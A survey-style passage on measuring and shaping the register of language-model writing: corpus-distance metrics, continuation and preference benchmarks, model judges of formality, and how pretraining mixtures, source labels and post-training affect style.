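Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points. The kernel is 1 for texts with identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth, σ, determines how quickly it falls, and the researchers based it on the median distance between human texts in the register. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

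It is large when texts resemble others from the same source more than they resemble texts from the other source.

A toy example with one feature and two texts from each source shows how MMD² is calculated. The human values are 0 and 1, the model's are 2 and 3, and σ is 1, so the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Values that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart have similarities of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The average similarity among the human texts, including each text's similarity to itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the model's average is the same. The four human-model pairs are 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart, so their average similarity is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222, or about 1.16. It would be 0 if the model's values were also 0 and 1, and it cannot exceed 2.

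MMD² reflects how much texts vary as well as their averages. If both of the model's texts had the value 0.5, their average would match the human average exactly, but MMD² would still be about 0.04 because the people's texts vary and the model's don't. Real models' texts also generally varied less than people's in every register except conversation.

Two samples of human texts also differ a little. To measure this, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of 600 human texts and compared them. In all five registers, the range covering 95% of these comparisons had an upper limit of about 0.0025. Every model exceeded that limit in every register.

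Which model wrote most like people depended on the register. Qwen 3 models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and instructions. Size didn't determine the order, since the larger Qwen 3 model has 32 billion parameters and two of its rivals have 70 billion. A developer who chose a model for its human-like news reports could get one that was worse than its rivals at writing instructions.

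Conversation seems to be the hardest register for the models. Their distances there were many times the human limit, a much larger multiple than for wikiHow instructions. Distances in different registers aren't strictly comparable, because each register has its own bandwidth, but a separate test gave the same result. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell human texts from models' texts using only the 67 features. It was right 98.8% of the time for conversation and between 92.0% and 95.4% for the other registers. The models' conversations were less involved than real ones, and they contained more constructions like "the friend with whom I went", where most people would say "the friend I went with".

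Part of this difficulty may come from the prompt, which asked for "a conversation" without mentioning that the human examples were transcripts of recordings. A model could reasonably have written dialogue like that in a novel. The researchers also made every reply begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is how an assistant talks and may have affected the wording that followed. They tried four other versions of the conversation prompt, at least one of which began with "Sure" instead. The distances changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any one distance.

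The feature counts behind these distances show that the models used longer words than people did in all five registers. They also nearly always used more nominalizations (nouns such as "negotiation" that come from verbs or adjectives) and more adjectives before nouns. In response to a Reddit prompt about how a Jeep had ended up in a rooftop office again, the human writer began with a roommate's leftover pizza and went straight into an argument with a police officer. Gemma 3 12B began with a "cavernous space" and "surprisingly resilient foliage". Its excerpt had ten adjectives before nouns, compared with two in the human writer's.

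### Continuing a text that a person began

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the rest. The English texts came from a collection of contemporary British writing that includes press, fiction and academic prose. The researchers compared each model's continuation with what the human author had written next on each of Biber's dimensions.

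People's style also changes in the course of a text. In this collection, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on dimension 1 than the first parts, on average, so they were slightly more informational. Milička and colleagues therefore scaled each model's shift by the natural variation between the two parts:

score on a dimension = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

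They combined the six scores into one by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same shift gets a higher score on a larger collection. Suppose the difference between the two parts of a text has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is 10/√100 = 1 with 100 texts and 10/√400 = 0.5 with 400. A model that shifts texts by 5 points would then score 5 with 100 texts and 10 with 400, although its shift is half a standard deviation in both cases. The scores are therefore good for ranking models on the same texts but less suitable for comparing collections. In the study, models did much worse in Czech, where the best overall score was about as bad as the worst in English. The Czech score combines eight dimensions instead of six and comes from different texts, so part of this gap may come from how the score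 is calculated. Some of it is surely real, since several models couldn't produce usable Czech at all.

In English, most models made texts more informational and more explicit about what they referred to. The shift in explicitness (dimension 3) was often very large. Its direction is a little uncertain, because the paper's table labels the two ends of this dimension the opposite way from Biber's loadings. But nominalizations raise the explicitness score, and Nieth and colleagues found that models overuse them, which fits the reported direction. Models imitated narrative style much better.

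The base version of Llama 3.1 did best, with a shift about as small as the one between the two parts of a human text. Reinhart and colleagues also found base models more human-like than tuned ones. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. One passage came from a memoir whose author used to say "Hope so!" whenever friends were encouraging. Llama continued in the same plain, confiding voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "deep, soul-sustaining hope".

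GPT-3.5's writing style changed a great deal when the researchers gave it the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, becoming more like that of later OpenAI models. A test that leaves out a product's system prompt may therefore measure a style that the product's users never see.

Continuing a text in the right register is easier than working out the register from a description. Five hundred words of memoir contain dozens of pronouns, contractions and past-tense verbs, and a model that keeps producing them at the same rate will score well, whether or not it could have chosen that register itself. A good score shows that a model can maintain an established register, but users rarely supply 500 words for it to continue.

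A bad score on continuation is more informative because a lack of cues can't explain it. GPT-4.5 had a long sample of the memoir's style and still wrote in a different one. Nieth and colleagues also tried an intermediate test, in which they added to the prompt up to three human texts from the same register but about other situations. The examples usually helped only a little, though they brought Llama 3.1 8B's stories and news much closer to human writing.

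### Rating one reply at a time

A comparison of corpora can't show whether a particular message, such as one to a landlord, was too stiff. Someone has to read the message to judge that. Convergence scores need only a message and a reply, but they measure similarity, and a reply can resemble the message and still be unsuitable.

*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models adapt to individual users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 50 users with detailed personalities and conversational styles, each of whom talked to the model being tested in ten sessions of five turns. After every turn, the simulated user rated the reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. One quality, formality matching, covered whether the reply fit the user's register, emoji and slang.

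| Model | Average score for formality matching |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.45 |

Rahman and colleagues describe formality matching and humour as the hardest of the seven qualities. These averaged 3.42 and 3.40, barely below the 3.43 for suitable length, so the order of the three means little. The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 is far too large to dismiss, but it still depends on the judgement of one model, which was both the user and the judge. To check the ratings, the researchers read replies to five of the 50 users and found that the ratings agreed well with their own impressions, though they report no figure for the agreement.

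The scale also treats a match as a success, even for a frightened user or one who asks for a letter to somebody else.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals explicitly with letters to other people. Its benchmark tests whether an AI assistant that works for one person over several months learns how that person likes to be treated. It has four simulated users, whose preferences come mostly from the scripts of television comedies and can differ between work and personal life. Tone is one of 14 preferences, with three possible levels of formality.

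| Level | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Casual | At least two colloquial markers, such as "gonna" or "wow", and no formal opening or sign-off |
| Consultative | At most one colloquial marker, complete sentences, and an offer or choice for the user |
| Formal | No contractions, a connective such as "therefore", and a conventional opening or closing |

Li and colleagues tell the judge, another language model, to score only the words addressed to the user, because an email the assistant drafts is addressed to a third party. If an assistant saved a complaint about the lost suitcase as an email draft, its "That's infuriating, sorry" would count towards the score and the complaint would not. Without this instruction, the judge could wrongly mark down a casual assistant for writing a suitably formal letter. In an ordinary chat, however, the letter appears inside the reply, and the judge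 would have to separate it from the words addressed to the user. The benchmark also doesn't score whether the letter's register suits the airline, which probably matters more to the user than how the assistant talks to them.

Counting markers helps judges agree, but a reply can meet the count and still be badly written. "Och aye, nae bother at all, pal" would pass as casual because the rule requires at least two colloquial markers and sets no maximum. Li and colleagues also point out that neutral prose is compatible with all three levels. A reply such as "The meeting is now at three" may suit a user perfectly without showing which level the assistant was aiming for.

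### Whether model judges read register as people do

In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) tested how models judge spelling, one small part of register. They wrote 70 pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". They asked 217 people born in the UK and twelve models to rate how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, both from 0 to 100, and to guess the writer's age. People rated the formality of "See you tomorrow" 71 on average and that of "See you 2morrow" 11.

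When the models saw both tweets in a pair, as the people had, the best ones seemed to agree closely with people. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with theirs. But a crude rule that rates every standard spelling about 100 and every other spelling about 0 reaches 0.72, even though it doesn't distinguish "2morrow" from a typing error.

Nguyen and Rosseel therefore also compared the differences in ratings within each pair. People's formality ratings for "tomorrow" and "2morrow" differed by about 60 points. A judge does well on this measure only if its differences are larger for pairs where people's are larger. The table shows correlations with people's ratings, averaged over formality, carefulness and age.

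| What the researchers compared | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with both tweets shown | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Differences within pairs, with both tweets shown | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Ratings, with one tweet shown at a time | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Differences within pairs, with one tweet shown at a time | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The crude rule's correlation on differences was about −0.06, so the models' answers reflect more than which spelling is standard. A correlation of 0.52 is also reasonable for this task, since one person's differences correlated at only 0.25 to 0.42 with the average of everyone else's. That comparison is rough, because each person rated just seven pairs on each quality, while the models' figures are averages over about 20 answers.

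The results with one tweet at a time are more worrying, because benchmarks such as LikeBench also have the judge rate one reply at a time. Some of the drop may reflect an unfair comparison, since the people the models were compared with had seen both tweets. Even so, a judge that compares two versions of a reply is likely to be more reliable than one that scores a single version.

GPT-5 also tended to confuse casual writing with careless writing. When a digit replaced part of a word, as in "2morrow", people's ratings fell by 56 points for formality but only 34 for carefulness, while GPT-5's fell by 49 and 62. People seem to have taken the spelling as deliberate. GPT-5 was harsher than people about carelessness for all seven kinds of spelling in the study. A judge that does this, or that marks down swearing between friends, could penalize a text to a friend for features that suit it.

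People's formality ratings of the same tweet had an average standard deviation of 17.4, compared with 6.7 for repeated ratings by GPT-5. Asking one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. A model's scores can therefore be consistent even when half the readers would like a message and the other half would find it rude.

Model judges seem reliable enough for large differences in register. In the game about awkward workplace emails, human annotators agreed well with a model's formality scores. Model judges are less reliable for fine differences, such as that between the two polite styles of Korean, where they needed an added check on sentence endings. A sensible procedure would use a program to count the features it can, have a model compare pairs of replies on the rest, and check a sample of the model's choices against those of the intended readers.

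### Human-like and appropriate

All the corpus measures assume that writing like people is good. Nieth and colleagues write that readers will find text unnatural if its features don't fit the register, but they didn't test this on readers. With 600 texts from each source, the method can detect differences that nobody reading a single text would notice. It also starts by giving each of the 67 features the same weight, although readers surely care more about some than others.

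A model's text can differ from people's because it is better. If a hospital's letters are hard to understand, a model that writes clear ones will be far from the hospital's corpus. Nieth and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to reduce the distance, but in this case that would make the letters worse. Similarly, someone who wants a practice dialogue for English learners probably doesn't want all the false starts of recorded speech.

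Counting grammatical features can also miss register failures. A program that does this would give nearly identical counts for "Please come back so that we can take another sample" and "Please come back so that we can take another stab", but only the first is suitable for a letter to a patient. The features don't cover layout either, so a condolence note with a bold heading and three bullet points could score as well as one without them. Nieth and colleagues acknowledge that the texts closest to human writing may not be accurate, fluent or convincing.

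These objections apply mainly to using the distance as a quality score. It works better as a way to flag differences for a person to assess. The choice of corpus also matters a great deal. A hospital could collect letters that patients had understood and found kind, and measure a model's distance from those. Comparing corpora can also reveal faults that people miss when they read one reply at a time. If a model writes 600 condolence notes with the same structure and the same three adjectives, each note could earn a good rating even though the set is repetitive.

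There is no obvious human corpus to compare a chatbot's own voice with, because no person has been in quite the same position. Researchers have to ask users instead, and their preferences differ. Li and colleagues summarize several such studies. In one, people who saw screenshots found a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked about their medical history. In another, people set the formality themselves and on average chose a level between informal and moderately formal. Their choices varied with the application but not predictably with their age, gender or job.

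### Separating ability from default behaviour

A reply in the wrong register can mean that the model couldn't write in the right one, or that it could have but didn't. Ability and default behaviour can differ widely. OLMo, for example, hardly used African American English until Kou and colleagues asked for it. A test that always states the style it wants measures ability, while one that never states it measures a mixture of ability, default behaviour and skill at reading the situation.

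Li and colleagues ran their benchmark on four models, with and without a prompt that stated and defined the user's preference. The judge scored how well each reply followed the preference, from 1 to 5. For the four preferences about style (tone, length, emotional warmth and how much to explain), the scores in their tables average about 3.6 without the information and 4.6 with it. Most of the shortfall in style therefore came from defaults that didn't suit the user, and the models could largely correct it once the prompt stated the preference.

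Assistants often kept to their defaults on five settings that Li and colleagues single out, even when the prompt stated the preference. These included brief answers and answers without reasons, and none concerned formality. Stating the preference raised the share of correct choices on these settings from 33% to 96%, but it raised the share of replies that scored 4 or more only from 24% to 59%. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

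A fuller test of register could use 100 facts that someone has to tell two different readers. For example, a doctor might have to explain a spoiled blood sample to a patient and report it to a consultant. The researcher would give the model each fact with three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What it contains | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Write a message saying the blood test needs repeating" | The default register |
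| Situation | The same request, plus "It's a letter to the patient" or "It's for the consultant, in the notes" | Whether the model adapts without being told how |
| Style | The same request and situation, plus "Use plain words and reassure her" or "One line, with the usual abbreviations" | Whether the model can write in the register |

The bare request doesn't identify the reader, so it has no correct answer, and the researcher would record which reader the message suits or whether the model asks who the reader is. For the other prompts, patients and consultants would see the two messages side by side, without labels, and choose the one they would rather receive. The model would pass for a given fact only if the patients chose the letter and the consultants chose the note. A model that wrote every message for patients would therefore fail for every fact, even though half its messages would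 suit their readers.

If a model conveyed 90 facts when the prompt specified the style but only 30 when it described the situation, the model could use the style but would be failing to choose it unasked, and better instructions or post-training might fix that. If it conveyed 30 in both cases, instructions about style would help little, and the model would probably need more examples of the registers.

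The wording of the request should stay the same throughout, since a casually worded request could make the reply casual whoever it is for. The researcher should also use the system prompt of the product that people will use. Finally, the test needs some pairs in which only an irrelevant detail changes, such as whether the patient lives in Glasgow or Bristol, to check that the model doesn't impose Scots on the patient in Glasgow.

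## What the pretraining mixture contributes

A model may write badly in a register because its training text contained little of it. In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which one. They treat a variety as a population of texts and a training corpus as a sample from it, so the model learns the variety that the sample represents.

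Grieve and colleagues' claim that a language model represents the variety of language it was trained on is partly true by definition, because any collection of texts is a sample of some variety. The claim is useful when developers want one variety but have collected another. For example, if they want a model of English and train it on web pages, they get a model of published English. Private conversation is probably the largest omission. Most of it leaves no written record, and the talk that does reach the web is mostly interviews, speeches and scripts, all meant for an audience. If Grieve and colleagues are right, a model asked for a chat between two friends will tend to write something closer to a script.

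Nieth and colleagues' models seemed to imitate conversation worse than any other register, which fits this prediction, but post-training or the wording of the prompts could also have caused that. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) similarly suggests that models imitate Czech styles less well than English ones because English dominates the training data.

### Sorting web pages by register

To test such predictions, researchers need to know which registers a corpus contains. Web pages don't come labelled by register, so linguists began by labelling them by hand. Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, describe the English corpus CORE, which has about 48,000 pages in eight main registers, such as narrative, opinion and interactive discussion. They then fine-tuned language models on the labelled pages to recognize the registers of new pages.

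For each page, a classifier of this kind estimates how likely each register is and assigns every label that passes a threshold, so a page can have one label, several or none. The best English classifier had an F1 score of 76%. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. Some of the errors reflect real uncertainty about the pages. When two trained annotators labelled pages independently, their agreement by the same measure was only 78% for French and 84% for Swedish.

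Hybrid pages, which combine registers, are particularly hard to classify. A recipe blog, for example, may be both narrative and instruction if it tells a long family story before listing the ingredients. About 12% of the pages in CORE have more than one label. The best classifier gave more than one label to only 41% of the hybrid pages in French and 33% in Swedish. It usually gave the rest a single label.

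*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) applied a later classifier to a whole web corpus built for training language models. The breakdown of the corpus's English part is below.

| Register | Typical pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Encyclopedias, information sites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 10.8% |
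| Interactive discussion | Forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 3.3% |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 0.2% |
| More than one label | Hybrids | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

These figures are approximate, since the classifier's F1 score was 77% on the languages it was trained on. They also depend on how the pages were collected. For example, narrative makes up 36% of CORE, twice its share here, and informational persuasion makes up less than 3%.

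The breakdown has no category for private conversation, and transcribed speech is very rare. But a model may still be able to learn a rare register. If 0.2% of a ten-trillion-token corpus were speech, that would be 20 billion tokens, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. A small share seems more likely to affect how often a model uses a register unprompted than whether it can use it. This argument is weaker for private messages, because a web corpus may contain almost none.

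### Training on one register at a time

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used the labels of the HPLT corpus to test what each register contributes. They trained one model on each of the nine main registers, one on each of two subregisters, news and description, and one on hybrid pages that both instruct and inform. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They used a less heavily cleaned version of the corpus because cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others.

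The researchers scored every model on nine multiple-choice tests. Four of them (MMLU, OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests) cover mainly science and academic subjects. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, PIQA covers how to do things with physical objects, and SIQA covers how people behave in social situations. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible way to complete a passage, and in WinoGrande it picks what a pronoun refers to. Guessing would give an average score of about 31%.

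The model trained on a random sample of all registers averaged 45.7%, higher than any model trained on one main register. The models trained on opinion and on how-to pages came closest, at 44.7% each. Narrative scored 44.1%, informational description 43.7%, interactive discussion 43.1%, and spoken text 42.2%. News scored 41.8%, which is surprisingly low for text that most editors would call good. Song lyrics and poems scored lowest at 35.8%, not far above guessing.

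Different registers helped with different tests. The model trained on how-to pages was among the best on PIQA and among the worst on MMLU. The model trained on narrative did well on social situations but barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. The model trained on hybrid pages scored 46.5%, higher than those trained on instructions or information alone, so discarding hybrid pages because they are hard to classify would remove some of the most useful text.

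Myntti and colleagues then combined registers in equal parts, always with 100 billion training tokens in total.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Instructive-informational hybrids, how-to, description | 46.6% |
| The same, plus opinion | 47.5% |
| The same, plus opinion and narrative | 47.2% |
| The same, plus opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
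| The same, plus opinion, narrative, discussion and spoken | 46.5% |

Adding opinion helped, mostly on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The paper attributes the later drop to both discussion and spoken text, but scores fell by about 0.9 points when discussion was added and barely changed when spoken text was. Discussion may not be harmful in itself, because each added register reduced the share of the others, and adding discussion cut opinion from a fifth of the mixture to a sixth. A fairer test would add discussion while keeping the amount of opinion and instruction constant. Each mixture also had only one training run, so a difference as small as that between 47.5% and 47.2% may be due to chance.

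The results give mixed support to another proposal by Grieve and colleagues, that the diversity of training text matters more than quantity. Training on the varied sample gave better results than training on any one main register, but the best mixture contained fewer registers than the full corpus.

### Mixtures chosen for test scores

None of the nine tests requires a model to write for a particular reader. The model trained on lyrics might write the best songs, and the one trained on forums might give the most natural reply to a friend, but neither ability could affect its score. Myntti and colleagues make this point about lyrics. Their study is good evidence that the register of training text affects small models' performance on knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't show which mixture would make a model better at choosing its wording.

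Other studies of training mixtures have the same limitation. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorials and comment sections. They defined formats by style, intent and venue, so the formats are close to registers, though each page gets only one. A large Llama model labelled 80,000 pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The researchers then searched for the mixture that would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag. Rebalancing the formats raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.4%, and rebalancing topics as well raised it to 54.6%.

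Of the mixtures for the two target tests, the one for MMLU gave more weight to academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the one for HellaSwag gave much more weight to tutorials. The best training text therefore depends on the purpose, and a developer who wanted natural letters or text messages would presumably need another mixture. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) points out that such studies vary topic, quality and format but not narrative structure.

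Developers can also change the mix of registers unintentionally when they keep only the pages that an automatic quality filter scores highly, as many do. Wettig and colleagues examined two widely used filters, one that selects for educational value and one that selects for similarity to a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Both increased the share of encyclopedia-style articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Random pages with the same proportions of topics and formats gave 84% of the educational filter's average improvement, so much of its benefit comes from favoring certain kinds of page rather than from picking better pages of each kind. This may be one reason models explain things readily but chat stiffly, though these studies did not measure the style of the models' output.

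Benchmarks such as that of Milička and colleagues compare the styles of finished models, which differ in size, training method and much else besides their data. Myntti and colleagues' models seem to allow a more direct test, because they differ almost only in the registers they learned from. They are also base models, so a researcher could give them the openings of conversations, letters and news reports and compare the continuations with what people wrote. If the model trained with forum pages continued conversations better than the one trained without them, a developer might accept a slightly lower score on science questions in exchange.

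### Putting a label on the source

Besides changing which pages a model learns from, developers can tell it where each page came from. Normally the model has to guess. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, set this out for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction for the next token is

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, source) × p(source | text)

where the sum runs over the two sources and "text" is everything so far. The second factor is the guess about the source. A few sentences that sound like Reddit can change it, whoever wrote them.

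The mixture affects how often a model predicts the optional word "that". Biber found that it is kept 14% of the time in conversation and 94% of the time in academic prose. Suppose the corpus has so much academic prose that, with no other clues, the model gives it nine times the probability of conversation. The model then predicts "that" with a probability of 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 14% = 86%, far too high for a chat. If the text is labeled "conversation", the 9-to-1 weighting no longer applies, and the prediction is 14% from the first clause.

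Labels could also teach a model to go from a short description of a setting to the language that suits it. Unlabelled text teaches this poorly because few documents describe their own situation. A note to a consultant doesn't begin by explaining that a junior doctor is writing to a busy senior colleague, so a model mainly learns from the note that clipped phrases go with abbreviations. Users, however, do describe situations ("it's for the consultant, in the notes") and expect the model to supply the wording, which training on labelled documents gives it practice in doing.

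In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website before each document for the first 90% of training, and the model learned to predict the document but not the name. They left the names out for the last 10% because models trained only on labelled text did worse without a label. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less data to match the average test score of an ordinary one.

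The labels also gave users some control over the finished model. It scored 60.9% on CommonsenseQA when each question followed the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Text generated after Wikipedia's address was much less toxic. Gao and colleagues also tested scrambled addresses, and concluded that labels speed up training mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A readable label would still be more useful than a code for choosing a register, because users could write the label themselves.

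The closest work to a test of register is by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with web addresses, quality scores or Wettig and colleagues' topic and format labels. Only addresses made training faster, but topic and format labels were effective for steering the output. To strengthen a label's influence, they calculated each token's score as

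score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with the label, and higher values exaggerate the difference the label makes.

Given Reddit's URL, one model continued "Paris is known for" in a chatty way, with "What if I told you" and a joke about the site's name. Given the *New York Times* URL, it wrote a numbered list beginning "1. Big." Fan and colleagues call this list factual and formal, but it reads more like a school exercise than a newspaper. They trained the model only on pages selected for educational value, so it may not have learned either site's style well. They had GPT-4o score other continuations for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, but not for whether the style suited the source.

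Labels of this kind don't separate register from topic. When Fan and colleagues used the label for personal blogs about fashion and set γ to 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". A user who asked for the tone of a fashion blog would not have wanted the facts to change. Raising γ also pushes a model towards whatever is most distinctive of a source, which resembles overusing Scots words in a reply to a Glaswegian.

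Training with source labels can also hurt performance when the prompt has no label. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages whose hidden sources they controlled. Training with labels improved performance when the text was long enough to reveal its source, but made it worse when it wasn't. Fan and colleagues found a milder version of this in English, where training with addresses raised average test scores by about one point when the prompt included five worked examples and made almost no difference without them. Requests such as "write a message saying the blood test needs repeating" are short and reveal little about the setting, so a model trained with labels may need one most for these requests, which may also be the ones where users are least likely to provide it.

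A website's name also describes a situation only crudely. Reddit hosts jokes, legal advice and messages of condolence, so you can't tell from its address how the writer and reader are related. A label such as "letter from a hospital to a patient" would be much closer to what a user might put in a request. Developers wouldn't have to write these labels by hand, since Gao and colleagues found that their method also works with topic labels written by a model.

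## What post-training does to register

Most people use a model only after post-training, which changes how often the model uses each register it learned from its training text. Post-training can shift the model's average style, for example toward denser prose. It can also narrow the model's range of styles, so that texts for different situations come out more alike.

### A denser style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested for a shift in register using about 12,000 English texts from six genres, including academic articles, fiction, news and speech. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the original continuation. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, so differences between the two versions can't come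 from pretraining.

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, while the base models stayed much closer to the human rate. The words after the comma in "We are repeating the test, ensuring the reliability of your results" are one such clause. GPT-4o, which is also instruction-tuned, differed from people in its use of several other constructions.

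| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "..., ensuring the reliability of your results" | 5.3 times |
| That-clause as subject | "That the cells burst is a nuisance" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization | "repetition", "reliability" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "time and effort" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that doesn't say who acted | "The sample was lost" | About half |

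Vocabulary shifted too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and put "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction, but the model also used them in other genres, where they are conspicuous. The style also appears when models edit. The models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested increased the use of adjectives in students' essays by 40% to 87%, although they were asked to make only minimal changes.

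Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduced most of the difference between the models' writing and people's. They couldn't tell whether it came from raters' preferences or from the tasks in the tuning data, such as summarization, because the companies don't document the process. Larger models didn't write more like people than smaller ones did.

The test probably favors base models, since continuing a text is all they do. Matching people's rates also doesn't make a text good. One base model's continuation repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times. A simple statistical classifier could tell base models' texts from people's only about 75% of the time, compared with over 90% for tuned models, but a more flexible classifier did well on both. The result for the tuned models is harder to explain away, because they departed from the right style even with 500 words of it to follow.

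The effect can also depend on the genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that continues text, although both had undergone some post-training. The two versions' scores for involvement and narrative differed mainly in fiction, but only slightly in news and academic prose.

### Less variety

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, studied how varied models' news writing is. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. The older models were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral from before October 2023. The newer ones were GPT-4o and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and Mistral. The researchers then identified the constructions in each sentence using a computer grammar of English that linguists had written by hand.

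One of their measures of variety was the Shannon index,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of each construction and the sum runs over all of them. A writer who uses four constructions equally often scores ln 4, or 1.39. One who chooses a favourite 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time scores 0.94. The index therefore falls when a writer relies on a few constructions, even if the writer still uses all the others occasionally.

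People used the most varied constructions, followed by the older base models and then the newer tuned models. The drop from older to newer models was even larger for types of word. Only 1% to 4% of the tuned models' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the base models' and about a third of the newspaper's.

Tuning may not be the only cause, because the tuned models were also newer and got different instructions, including a request for one paragraph of several sentences. GPT-4o wrote very few quotations, and Gude and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained to avoid false statements. Quotations are typical of the news register, but a model that had only a headline would have had to invent them.

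Whether post-training reduces variety also depends on what researchers compare. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies with differing results. In one, tuned models had a more varied vocabulary than base models but less varied meanings. In another, preference training reduced variety among answers to the same request more than variety among answers to different requests. Variety across different requests matters more for register. A hospital needs its letter to a patient about a repeat blood test to differ from its note to the consultant, but it doesn't need ten versions of the letter.

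A loss of variety in models could also affect how people write. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, using language models was making people's writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

### One request at every stage of training

Studies of finished models can't show which stage of post-training changes the style. Kou and colleagues examined ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They wrote 287 everyday requests, each in standard American English, in an informal and a formal version, and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English). In one pair of prompts, the user's sister either "keep dragging me to the movies" or "keeps dragging me to the movies".

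They scored the replies on the same scale as those of deployed chatbots, the convergence ratio:

convergence ratio = (rate in replies to the variety − rate in replies to standard English) / (rate in requests in the variety − rate in requests in standard English)

For grammar, the rate is the percentage of places where a feature could occur that actually contain it. Suppose informal forms fill 60% of such places in the informal requests and 10% in the standard ones. If they fill 15% in replies to the informal requests and 10% in replies to the standard ones, the ratio is (15 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.10. For spelling and some varieties, the researchers instead counted features per 100 words. They excluded quotations and phrases copied from the request.

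The results for OLMo-2-7B are below.

| Stage | Informal wording | British spelling | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted in the chat format | 0.413 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| Base model, continuing a transcript | 0.023 | 0.171 | 0.001 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| After preference optimization | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.000 |

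The fall in British spelling from 0.171 to 0.058 is fairly certain, because the base model scored well above 0.058 however the researchers prompted it. The fall in informality from 0.413 to 0.009 is larger but less certain, because the base model scored 0.413 only in the chat format that the later stages use. When it continued a transcript of a user talking to an assistant, it scored 0.023, which is lower than the model's score after supervised fine-tuning.

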